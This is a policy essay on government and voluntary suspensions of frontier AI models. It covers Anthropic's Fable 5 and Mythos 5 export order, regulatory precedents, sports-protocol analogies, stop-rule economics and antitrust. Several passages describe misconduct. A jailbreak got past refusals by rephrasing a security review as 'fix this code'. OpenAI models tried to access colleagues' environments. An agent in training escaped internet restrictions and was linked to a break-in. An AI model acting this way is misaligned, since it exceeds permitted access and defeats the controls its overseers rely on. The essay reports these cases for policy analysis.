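Mythos 5 and Fable 5 run on the same underlying model, which finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. Fable 5, the public version, came out on 9 June with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that look like hacking.

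Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. According to CEPA (2026), a policy institute, they gave Fable 5 open-source code that contained both known flaws and flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but when the researchers then asked it to "fix this code", it identified the flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw.

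On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reported that the officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

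The two sides describe Friday 12 June differently. An official told Axios that the government spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said that officials called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without giving further details. The models were still running when the deadline passed. Commerce's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and Anthropic had taken the models offline by about 10 p.m.

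### Why everyone lost access

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice, effective immediately, that requires a single company to get a licence before exporting something. American export law can also treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. The order therefore applied to a French engineer in Paris or on a work visa in San Francisco, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff.

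Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it could comply immediately only by cutting off everyone. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for breaches, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) reported that the Pentagon and other agencies were still using Anthropic's most advanced models, so some government users may have kept their access.

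Officials had defined the suspension by nationality, and Anthropic had no way to suspend access on that basis. An outside decision-maker would need to know beforehand what a developer can switch off separately, and might require it to build narrower controls. Even with those, switching off one capability might not have been enough in this case, because the bypass looked like ordinary debugging. But Anthropic might have been able to limit Fable 5 to customers whose identity it had already checked.

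Lawyers also doubted that Commerce had the power to do this. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal theory plausible and thought it fitted a model's weights best, because they are the technology itself. But customers only use the model remotely, and according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, regulators have traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. A lawsuit challenged the order on 23 June, a week before Commerce withdrew it.

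### Whether the models were dangerous

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Politico quoted a senior official who called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours". Someone familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that officials would never have acted if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access itself.

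Anthropic considered the finding minor. It later tested at least eight other models, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and all could produce the same exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and said the researchers had asked the questions defenders normally ask. Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter against the order, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

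Anthropic has the better technical argument, because others can repeat its comparison and the officials have offered no similar test in public. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau that oversees export controls, told a congressional committee in July that the order was based on the government's own risk evaluation, not on a phone call. He also confirmed that no other department had reviewed it (S&P Global, 2026).

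Even so, an outsider who removes a system on suspicion will often be wrong. NFL doctors send more than half the players they examine back to play. The order had a more basic fault. Before 12 June, no rule specified how serious a jailbreak had to be before a model came off the market. An official told Axios that other models posed no comparable threat because they fell short of Mythos. That was in effect a capability threshold, but the government announced it only after applying it.

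Without a fixed sign, it was also hard to tell whether the June order was motivated by caution or revenge. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year for refusing to let it use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the defence secretary celebrated the order. Sacks denied any connection. Security agencies separately complained that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to those receiving Mythos, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having ties to China. According to Herrera and Nolan, the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls even before Fable 5 came out. If the agencies' main worry was who had Mythos, removing a few customers would have dealt with it.

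### A negotiated return

Fortune (2026) reported that US officials told Anthropic they would lift the restrictions once the company had addressed their security concerns. The officials did not publish a list of what the company had to do. Anthropic's technical staff went to Washington, and its co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick. Amodei stayed in the background, which helped reduce friction. That was sensible, but personal relations should not affect the decision on whether a system is safe to return.

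On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 back for about 100 American organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed off. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first, presumably because the government could choose who used it.

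Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. His letter listed three commitments by Anthropic, all of them promises about future conduct rather than test results. According to a summary by the law firm Spencer Fane, Anthropic committed to detect and address security risks proactively, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity.

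Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocks more harmless coding requests. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, the new classifier is unlikely to fully explain why officials changed their minds. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) said it was unclear which changes had satisfied them.

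### Earlier orders in California and Italy

On 2 October 2023 a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on 24 October, with immediate effect. It judged the cars unsafe and accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information. The department said Cruise had at first shown it video that ended before the car dragged a pedestrian. Cruise disputed this claim. The department received the full recording on 13 October and took 11 days to act.

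State regulations already allowed suspension on both grounds, though in broad terms. The department also kept the suspension fairly narrow, since Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver. In August, after a collision with a fire engine, it had asked for an even narrower restriction, and Cruise halved its driverless fleet.

The department told Cruise what it had to do to apply for reinstatement but set no timetable. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide two days later and recalled 950 cars to change their software. It never regained the permits, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024. Passengers could take another cab, so most of the harm fell on the company. The dispute over the video probably made that harm much greater, because a regulator that distrusts a company's evidence has little basis for letting it resume service.

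At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It cited a leak of users' data, the lack of a legal basis for collecting personal data to train the model, and the absence of age checks. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy almost immediately. Less than two weeks later, the authority published a list of conditions with deadlines. OpenAI met the first of them, and the service returned on 28 April, although OpenAI still had to add stronger age checks. A company could meet these legal requirements with notices and forms, and it is much easier to verify those than to verify that a model is safe.

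Two economists, David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, tried to measure how that month affected programmers' work by comparing Italy with other European countries on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. In their first analysis, in 2023, they found that the Italians' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while more people used tools for getting round internet blocks. In a later version with many more programmers, they found that experienced programmers did less routine work, but less experienced ones briefly produced more and better code. The evidence for a large loss of productivity is therefore weak, at least for a tool that was four months old.

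The same authority acted against the Chinese developer DeepSeek in January 2025, two days after asking the company how it handled personal data. DeepSeek had replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. A regulator cannot agree on conditions for return with a company that rejects its authority. DeepSeek had also released its model's weights, so Italians could still run their own copies.

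| Case | Sign | Who decided | Speed | Main cost | Route back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | A reported jailbreak; no sign fixed in advance | US commerce secretary | One day after Amazon's call | Customers lost both models, including for cyberdefence | Negotiation; 18 days |
| Cruise, 2023 | A crash, and disputed evidence about it | California's vehicle department | 22 days after the crash | Cruise's driverless business | Steps towards reinstatement; Cruise never regained the permits |
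| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | A data leak and suspected breaches of privacy law | Data protection authority | About ten days after the leak | Italian users lost the service | Published conditions; four weeks |
| DeepSeek in Italy, 2025 | Unsatisfactory answers about personal data | Data protection authority | Two days after its questions | Access to DeepSeek's own service | None agreed |

### The cost of a false stop

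The Fable case was probably a false stop, meaning a suspension that no danger justified. It may have done the most harm to computer security. The security adviser Camille Stewart Gloster said in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) that companies with Mythos were using it to find flaws in their own systems before attackers did. She feared that the order had shortened the time left to prepare.

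An earlier preview of Mythos had found more than 10,000 serious flaws between April and late May, or roughly 200 a day, according to Anthropic figures in IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*. At that rate, two weeks without Mythos 5, before its partial return, would have delayed the discovery of nearly 3,000 flaws. The true number is probably lower, since IBTimes UK reported that some American partners kept the preview and others turned to older models.

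A suspension can also discourage people from reporting problems. One Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues joked that their company had "snitched" on Anthropic. If a report can take a business partner's best product off the market, the next company to find a weakness may not report it. Developers might also try to avoid a similar order by removing security skills that defenders need.

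A missed stop, where a dangerous system stays in use, could do far more harm. IBTimes UK reported that Senator Mark Warner said a general had told him Mythos broke into almost all of the classified systems it attacked in an authorised test, within hours. A hostile government with unrestricted use of such a model could do more damage than an 18-day suspension would. But Amazon's researchers had obtained help with a few simple flaws, which is far less than unrestricted use would allow.

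The faster a suspended model can be examined, the weaker the evidence an outsider needs to justify stopping it. In a hypothetical case, suspending a model costs $50 million a day, and the danger, if real, would cause $5 billion in damage before anyone could contain it. If the examination takes one day, the stop is worthwhile when the chance of real danger is above 1 percent, because 1 percent of $5 billion is $50 million. If it takes 18 days, the stop costs $900 million, so the chance has to be above 18 percent.

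An official may not feel this pressure to be quick. The June order harmed Anthropic and its customers, while the officials who issued it would have taken much of the blame if they had done nothing and an attack had followed. A developer has the opposite bias, toward keeping the system running. One remedy would be a levy on all large developers to compensate customers for a false stop. An automatic expiry date for the order would be simpler and would give the official a reason to finish the examination.

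### Substitutes and older models

Sports limit how much removing a player hurts the team by allowing a substitute, who may well be a worse player but keeps the team at full number. NFL teams may substitute freely between plays, and rugby allows a temporary replacement during the ten-minute check. Soccer permits few substitutions, but since 2024 its laws have let competitions give each team an extra permanent one for a suspected concussion. When a team uses it, the opponent gets an additional substitution too.

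The nearest thing an AI system has to a substitute player is an older model. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available in June, and 9to5Mac reported that new sessions in the Claude products would run on a different model. Anthropic also made Opus 4.8 the permanent substitute for requests to Fable 5 that a classifier blocks.

There is some evidence that switching to another model works for routine tasks. Opus 4.8 found the same flaws in code as Fable 5 had in Amazon's report, so a programmer with similar code would have lost little by switching. But *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained after Fable 5 returned that it had become worse and more restrictive with coding. These complaints are not measurements, and they also cover requests that Fable 5 refused altogether.

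Each side's argument about the danger weakens its argument about how much the suspension harmed defenders. Anthropic maintained that older models could do everything that alarmed the officials, in which case defenders could have used them to continue that work during the suspension. The government believed that only Mythos-class models could do the dangerous work, but that would mean defenders had no substitute for them either. Most likely, simple checks continued and the search for the hardest flaws slowed.

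Fable 5 was also unusually easy to replace, because it had been public for only four days and customers had been using something else the week before. After a year, they would have adapted their instructions and software to it, and might have forgotten which of their tools depended on it.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to look for such hidden connections, including software that automatically adopts the newest model. It added that switching to another model may need its own review, for instance of data-handling rules or promises to customers. A hospital cannot complete such a review in an evening, so it would have to approve a second model in advance and practise switching to it. The developer would need enough spare computing power to run the older model for everyone at once.

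An older model is not a useful substitute for a suspended one if it has the same fault. For example, if both models had learned the same way of evading their restrictions, the outsider would have to suspend both, and customers would need a model from another developer or a way to work without AI.

### What a return test would have to show

Athletes know before the season starts what steps they must complete to return to play after a suspected concussion, and a clinician decides whether they have completed them. Their club does not negotiate the steps with the league while they wait. Mythos 5's limited return looked like a first step of this kind, but nobody announced the conditions for taking the next one.

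A suspended AI system needs two ways to return to service, one for a false alarm and one for a repaired fault. For a false alarm, an independent evaluator would have to show that the sign that prompted the suspension did not reveal any serious danger. Anthropic's comparison with other models was this kind of evidence. If the rule had required such a comparison from the start, an outside laboratory with Amazon's report could probably have repeated it within days.

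A draft scale from Anthropic would make such comparisons more systematic. It rates a jailbreak from 0 to 4 based on how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily others can find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools is rated 0 regardless of the other three factors. Amazon's jailbreak would be rated 0, based on Anthropic's account of it.

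A confirmed 4 on the scale, for example, could also serve as a warning sign. But a regulator should not simply adopt the scale, because Anthropic drafted it after its own models had been off the market, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which also sell AI, are helping to develop it. Even for the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises immediate "preliminary mitigations", which need not include a suspension.

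A repaired system has to pass a harder test. The evaluator should first try to reproduce the original fault in the product customers will use, with all its safeguards on. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the evaluator can be about 95 percent confident that the true success rate is below 1 percent. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 failed attempts. The difference matters because attackers can keep trying. At a 1 percent success rate, an attacker has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts.

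The evaluator should then try variations the developer has not seen. Anthropic's figure of more than 99 percent covers the specific technique in Amazon's report, and a classifier that recognises "fix this code" might miss a differently worded request. The evaluator should also measure how much harmless work the repair blocks, because a product that refuses ordinary debugging may be safe but of little use to the people who depended on it.

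A developer has to be able to meet the standard. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials at one point insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible for any current model. To clear a player after a concussion, a doctor checks that he has recovered and doesn't require proof that he will never have another.

After passing, the system could return first to customers whose identity the developer has checked, while the evaluator reads its logs. After a fixed period without the sign, it could return to the public. If the sign came back, the system would drop back a stage, as an athlete does when symptoms return.

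## Whether a stop rule survives competition

While a suspended system waits to pass such a test, rival developers can keep selling theirs. A football team is also at a disadvantage while doctors examine its quarterback, yet NFL clubs accept the concussion protocol and mostly follow it. The league has enforcement advantages that no AI regulator has.

### Why football clubs accept the rule

The NFL and the players' union write one concussion protocol for every club. Any club can lose its quarterback under the protocol, so over the years it disadvantages each club roughly equally. A club that dislikes the protocol cannot switch leagues to avoid it, because no other league offers comparable opponents or television money.

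AI developers have no such league. They answer to different governments, write most of their own stop rules, and can compete without joining anything. Many of their customers could switch to another model within a day.

The NFL needs penalties to enforce its concussion protocol. Under *NFL Game Concussion Protocol Enforcement*, a section of the league's collective agreement with the players' union, the NFLPA, club staff face discipline if they "knowingly and materially" skip a mandatory step. The league, the union or the player involved can complain. Representatives of the league and the union then interview witnesses, study the game film and report within two weeks. If the two sides still disagree three weeks after the complaint, the case goes to an impartial arbitrator.

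The arbitrator has no medical training and may judge only whether staff followed the steps, not whether they gave good care. The arbitrator also considers whether the checklist was ambiguous, whether the player interfered, and whether "competitive concerns" motivated the breach.

On 9 November 2017, Seattle's quarterback, Russell Wilson, took a hit to the chin in the third quarter against Arizona. The referee sent him off for an evaluation, but Wilson returned within minutes, before it was complete. Seattle won 22–16, according to The Sports Xchange's *Seahawks fined $100,000 for violating concussion protocol* (2017). Six weeks after the game, the league and the union announced a $100,000 fine and remedial training for the coaches and medical staff, according to the NFL website's *Seahawks fined for not following concussion protocol*.

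Sky Sports' *Seattle Seahawks fined for Russell Wilson concussion violation* noted that no club had paid such a fine before. Seattle accepted the penalty but blamed "confusion on the sideline" and called the breach unintentional, according to Larry Brown Sports' *Seahawks say concussion protocol violation was ‘unintentional,’ accept fine* (2017). If so, the club may not have knowingly broken the protocol.

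Seattle kept its win, and a rough calculation shows that a $100,000 fine is a weak deterrent. Nobody publishes a price for an NFL win, but suppose that keeping the quarterback in the game raises the chance of winning by two percentage points. Even if the fine were certain, it would deter only a club that valued a win at less than $5 million. NFL clubs take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year, so some probably value an important win at more than that.

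The league can impose a penalty that would matter more to clubs. When it announced the scheme in 2016, it reserved the power to take away draft picks, which are a club's rights to sign new players from college, if the breach had a competitive motive. Losing picks weakens a club in later seasons, so the club loses the same kind of advantage it hoped to gain.

Most clubs comply, probably not only because of the fine but also because spotters, officials and a television audience are watching and the doctors have medical licences to protect. No such audience is watching when a developer ignores a warning sign in its own logs.

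### Two developers and a warning sign

An invented example shows why competitors might want a stop rule and still break it. Two developers sell similar models, and in each round one of them sees a warning sign in its own system. If that firm keeps the system running, both firms can expect to lose 4 each through lawsuits, lost trust and harsher laws for the whole industry. If it stops the system, the danger passes, but it loses 7 in sales and its rival gains 5 from customers who switch.

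| Invented example, per round | Firm that sees the sign | Its rival |
|---|---|---|
| The firm continues | loses 4 | loses 4 |
| The firm stops | loses 7 | gains 5 |

Suppose each firm is equally likely to see the sign. Without a rule, the firm that sees it continues, and both lose 4 every round. If both obey a stop rule, each loses 7 half the time and gains 5 the other half. That is an average loss of 1 per round, so both are better off with the rule.

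But once a sign appears, the firm that sees it would lose 7 by stopping and only 4 by continuing, so it saves 3 by breaking a rule it had good reason to support. A fine will deter it only if the amount multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds 3. If the chance is one in ten, the fine must exceed 30.

California's maximum penalty under SB 53, $1 million per violation, looks tiny by this standard. The Chinese business reporter Liu (2026) writes in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* that Anthropic told investors its annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. A fine of 3 percent of annual turnover, as in the EU's rules for general-purpose models, would equal about 11 days' revenue. That might deter a developer from dodging a short suspension of one product if it expected to be caught.

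Firms that meet repeatedly have another reason to obey the stop rule. A firm loses 3 more today by stopping than by continuing, but it saves an average of 3 in every later round that the arrangement survives. If one breach would end the arrangement, a firm that expects at least one more round gains nothing by cheating. This works only if the rival can see a breach and later rounds matter to the firm. They would matter little to a developer that expected its next model to put it permanently ahead.

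The rule looks worse to a firm that expects to see most of the signs. If its share of them is *p*, it loses 7*p* − 5(1 − *p*), or 12*p* − 5, per round under the rule. When *p* is above 75 percent, this is more than the 4 it loses with no rule. A leading developer may be in this position, because its models reach dangerous abilities first and it has many users who might report a fault.

A stop rule that relied on developers' own reports would penalise the firm that monitored most carefully, since a rival that looked less closely would find fewer warning signs to report. Outside observers would help, as would a minimum standard of monitoring for every developer.

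Compensation could also persuade the leader to accept the rule. If the leader expected to account for 80 percent of the signs, it would lose 4.6 a round under the rule, 0.6 more than without it. Its rival would gain 2.6 a round instead of losing 4, so it could easily cover the leader's extra loss. A levy on all developers could provide this compensation by covering part of a suspended firm's losses.

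These figures include only the two firms' losses. Harm to everyone else would strengthen the case for the rule but would not make either firm more willing to obey it.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic tried to bind itself before any law did, with its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy used "if-then" commitments, which required the company to have stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability. Anthropic also committed to pausing training if its models' abilities outran its safety measures, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

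Anthropic hoped that competitors would copy the policy, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. It also hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade governments and other developers to act together. It expected to need their help at the highest levels, where some safeguards might be beyond any single company.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) replaced the policy with version 3.0 and gave three reasons:

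- The thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that it was high. Longer laboratory studies were also inconclusive, and by the time they finished, more powerful models were available.
- Government had moved slowly and was giving priority to competitiveness and growth.
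- One company might be unable to meet the highest requirements. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting model weights against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

The ambiguity is a real difficulty, but the old policy still worked inside the company. When Anthropic could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the stricter safeguards anyway, much as the NFL keeps a player out when in doubt. However, Anthropic could not use the ambiguous results to persuade anyone else. The other two reasons for the change also concern what governments and competitors had failed to do, so the change supports the view that a demanding promise is hard to keep alone.

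Anthropic considered defining the higher levels loosely enough to comply easily, but rejected this as contrary to the policy's spirit. Instead, it separated what it would do regardless of what its rivals did from what it recommended for the whole industry. It also began publishing a roadmap of safety goals and publicly grading itself on them, though it does not treat them as hard commitments.

Under the new policy, Anthropic would delay a potentially catastrophic system only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", according to a passage quoted in Foxxelabs' *Anthropic Weakens Safety Commitments as Competitive Pressures Mount, While Cross-Industry Collaboration Advances*. This is partly reasonable, because a pause by a developer in second place might only help the one in front. But the promise then applies only when Anthropic has the least to lose by keeping it,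 and Anthropic itself judges whether its lead is significant.

Foxxelabs described the revision as a response to competition. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) also cited it as a sign that commercial and national rivalry was weakening safety rules. Anthropic can fairly reply that it changed the policy openly, before its models reached the highest levels. Because the change came that early, nobody found out whether Anthropic would have kept the original promise once doing so became expensive.

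Anthropic has since adopted smaller restraints without waiting for its rivals. These include the 14-day limit on using new models for research and the six-week training delay in November, neither of which took a product away from customers.

### OpenAI's stops in 2026

OpenAI had promised less but went further in practice. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, disclosed that the company had paused staff access to a model trained for long tasks. During limited internal use, the model had failed in new ways that tests before deployment had missed.

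OpenAI then built new tests and monitoring, and replayed some of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. The missed misconduct included failed attempts to log in to other employees' computing environments without a good reason, which some of those employees might have considered more serious.

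This was a suspension, because staff were already using the model. Access ended before the repair, as in football, where the player's removal comes first. No outsider ordered the suspension, and no customer lost a product.

The next stop was mainly a pause in training. After linking its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI halted research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use internet-connected tools. It then decided case by case which runs could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI announced these measures on 18 August, citing the break-in and the early evidence about Astra.

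OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run and many jobs involving Astra were still on hold at that point. Smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customers' products continued, according to Fortune. OpenAI made these decisions itself. An official told Axios that the company had voluntarily told the White House it planned to delay Astra. Liu reported that Altman still expected to release a new model soon and that the pause would affect later ones.

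The third stop began on 20 September, after an agent in training reached a public chatbot through the gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions. Kahn (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that this was the first such breach OpenAI had reported since tightening its controls in August. In arguing that the run was safe, OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

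OpenAI first stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models. It would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and attacking its own defences to look for others, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The pause therefore had a stated test for resuming, although OpenAI both set the test and judged whether it had passed. The pause ended on 1 October.

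If staff were using those models with tools in their daily work, the September stop was also partly a suspension. OpenAI did not announce that it was withdrawing any product from customers.

On 28 September, before the pause ended, OpenAI proposed more generally, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run at the frontier. The company admitted that such documents could not yet match the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power.

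### How much the stops cost against rivals

OpenAI's record is evidence against the claim that no company will stop alone. It paused in August despite commercial reasons to keep going. Liu reported that OpenAI's second-quarter revenue was $6.7 billion, compared with more than $11.5 billion for Anthropic, and that OpenAI's operating loss had grown to $12.3 billion. Anthropic did not join the pause, and maintained that its guardrails prevented the behaviour that might make one necessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

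But OpenAI had just attacked another company by accident, and carrying on might have harmed it more than the pause. Some online commenters quoted by Liu suspected the pause was marketing. Others worried that developers would start using safety pauses to explain training runs that had gone badly. People outside the company could not tell whether the pause was really for safety, and they also had to trust OpenAI that it had fixed the problem. An independent officer who confirmed the sign and the repair could have resolved both doubts.

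A company also loses less by pausing training than by withdrawing a popular product. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that demand for Astra was so high in September that OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company short of computing power can pause a training run and use some of the freed capacity to serve customers, whereas OpenAI would have to turn Astra's customers away if it suspended the model.

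Rivals can take business quickly. Hours after the Pentagon cut its use of Claude in a dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, Axios reported. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought its agreement left broad room for military use. Anthropic had refused certain uses of its models rather than suspending them, but at least one large customer still found a replacement quickly.

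Anthropic survived both the loss of that customer and the 18-day federal order in June. In late July, Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) called the company's position "arguably the strongest of any AI lab in the world", with business customers still paying premium prices. Few customers depended on Fable 5 when the order came, but a developer whose other products remain available still seems able to survive a suspension of two or three weeks. The same suspension could ruin a smaller company with only one model.

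### Why rivals cannot simply agree to stop

Developers could remove the competitive penalty by agreeing to stop on the same signs, but in the United States that agreement might be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm, a test called the rule of reason. They treat a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, as illegal whatever the justification.

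As Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, a joint pause looks much like one because competitors would be promising each other not to develop or release products. Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, examines the problem using a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. A developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models. Work resumes when the models meet defined safety thresholds.

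The antitrust risk of a stop rule depends on how the developers set it up. If each company decides for itself whether to pause under public pressure, there is no agreement for a court to strike down. A formal contract to pause together carries the most risk. Separate contracts between each company and a shared auditor are easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still hold back another company's products.

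Features such as binding commitments, a duty to notify rivals, inspections, and consequences for cheating make a pause credible, but they also help to prove that an agreement exists.

Pleading safety may not help. The Supreme Court rejected that defense from an association of engineers, which had argued that its ban on competitive bidding was needed because price competition would endanger the public. Felstead accepts that a court might be more lenient about a catastrophic risk to people outside the industry, but a developer's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation and damages of three times the plaintiffs' losses.

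Antitrust law gives sports leagues more room to cooperate than most competitors get. In NCAA v. Board of Regents, a case about television rights to college football, the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason because teams have to agree on some rules to have a game, but it still struck down the television restrictions. AI developers would find it harder to claim the same leniency, since they can sell their models without agreeing on rules with each other.

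In April 2026 Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, warned AI companies about unlawful collaboration and information-sharing, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini went further and sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers.

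The plaintiffs allege that the companies made an illegal deal, largely on 12 September, to slow down. Amodei published an essay that day calling for industry-wide cooperation on a slowdown, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly supported him. The plaintiffs also cite the employees' statement from July. They argue that slower progress makes a subscription worth less (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

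The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own or to developers asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to AP's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Felstead's analysis, which predates the case, suggests that their hardest task will be showing that a few public statements of support amounted to an agreement.

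Amodei anticipated this difficulty in his essay, writing that it would help if the government mediated talks between the companies "or at least" enabled them, and asking for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety discussions. Altman replied that safety work need not wait for a waiver, AP reported. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman also backed independent auditors and shared standards, and said that pacing did not mean an end to innovation.

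Altman is probably right about much of this work, because developers can improve their own safeguards and hire auditors without promising one another anything. Amodei's request matters more for an agreed halt, which Felstead considers the form of cooperation most likely to raise antitrust concerns.

A government rule avoids most of the antitrust problem. Felstead points out that if a statute required developers to stop when they crossed specified thresholds, they would be obeying the law, not conspiring. He calls legislation the cleanest solution but the least likely one in the near term. In the meantime, he wants the antitrust agencies to publish guidance on when they would weigh a pause's benefits instead of condemning it outright.

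A removal rule has a further legal advantage over a joint pause. An official who found a warning sign in one company's system would suspend only that system, and its competitors would not promise anything or hold back their own products. The companies would still need to be careful about agreeing among themselves how to respond. An industry body modeled on the NFL's league office, with developers writing and enforcing the rule together, would bring back the antitrust problem.

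### Rivals outside the rule

A national law cannot bind every competitor. In the invented example, if customers who leave a suspended model all go to a foreign developer that the rule does not cover, the domestic rival no longer gains 5. Each domestic firm then loses 7 half the time and nothing the other half, so its average loss rises from 1 to 3.5, only slightly better than the loss of 4 without a rule.

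Even that small advantage depends on the danger disappearing when the model stops. If more than an eighth of the expected harm continues through the foreign model, the two domestic firms are better off without the rule. The public might still benefit, but the firms would have a strong argument against the rule to give legislators, and some would no doubt exaggerate it.

Governments have some power over foreign developers that want to sell in their market. They can require local companies to stop using a foreign service, or block it, though some people will bypass the block. The EU's duty to suspend a high-risk system will fall on the organisation using it, wherever the developer is based.

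Open-weight models are harder to suspend because no official can recall the copies. A government can still act against hosting companies and large businesses that use a dangerous model, and few people own the expensive computers that the biggest models need. These limits would protect ordinary customers better than they would stop a well-funded attacker with a private copy.

Before suspending a model because of what attackers can do with it, an official should check whether a foreign or downloadable model can do the same. If one can, the suspension will cost the developer sales and give defenders little protection. Otherwise, defenders will have until a rival catches up to repair the flaws the model has found.
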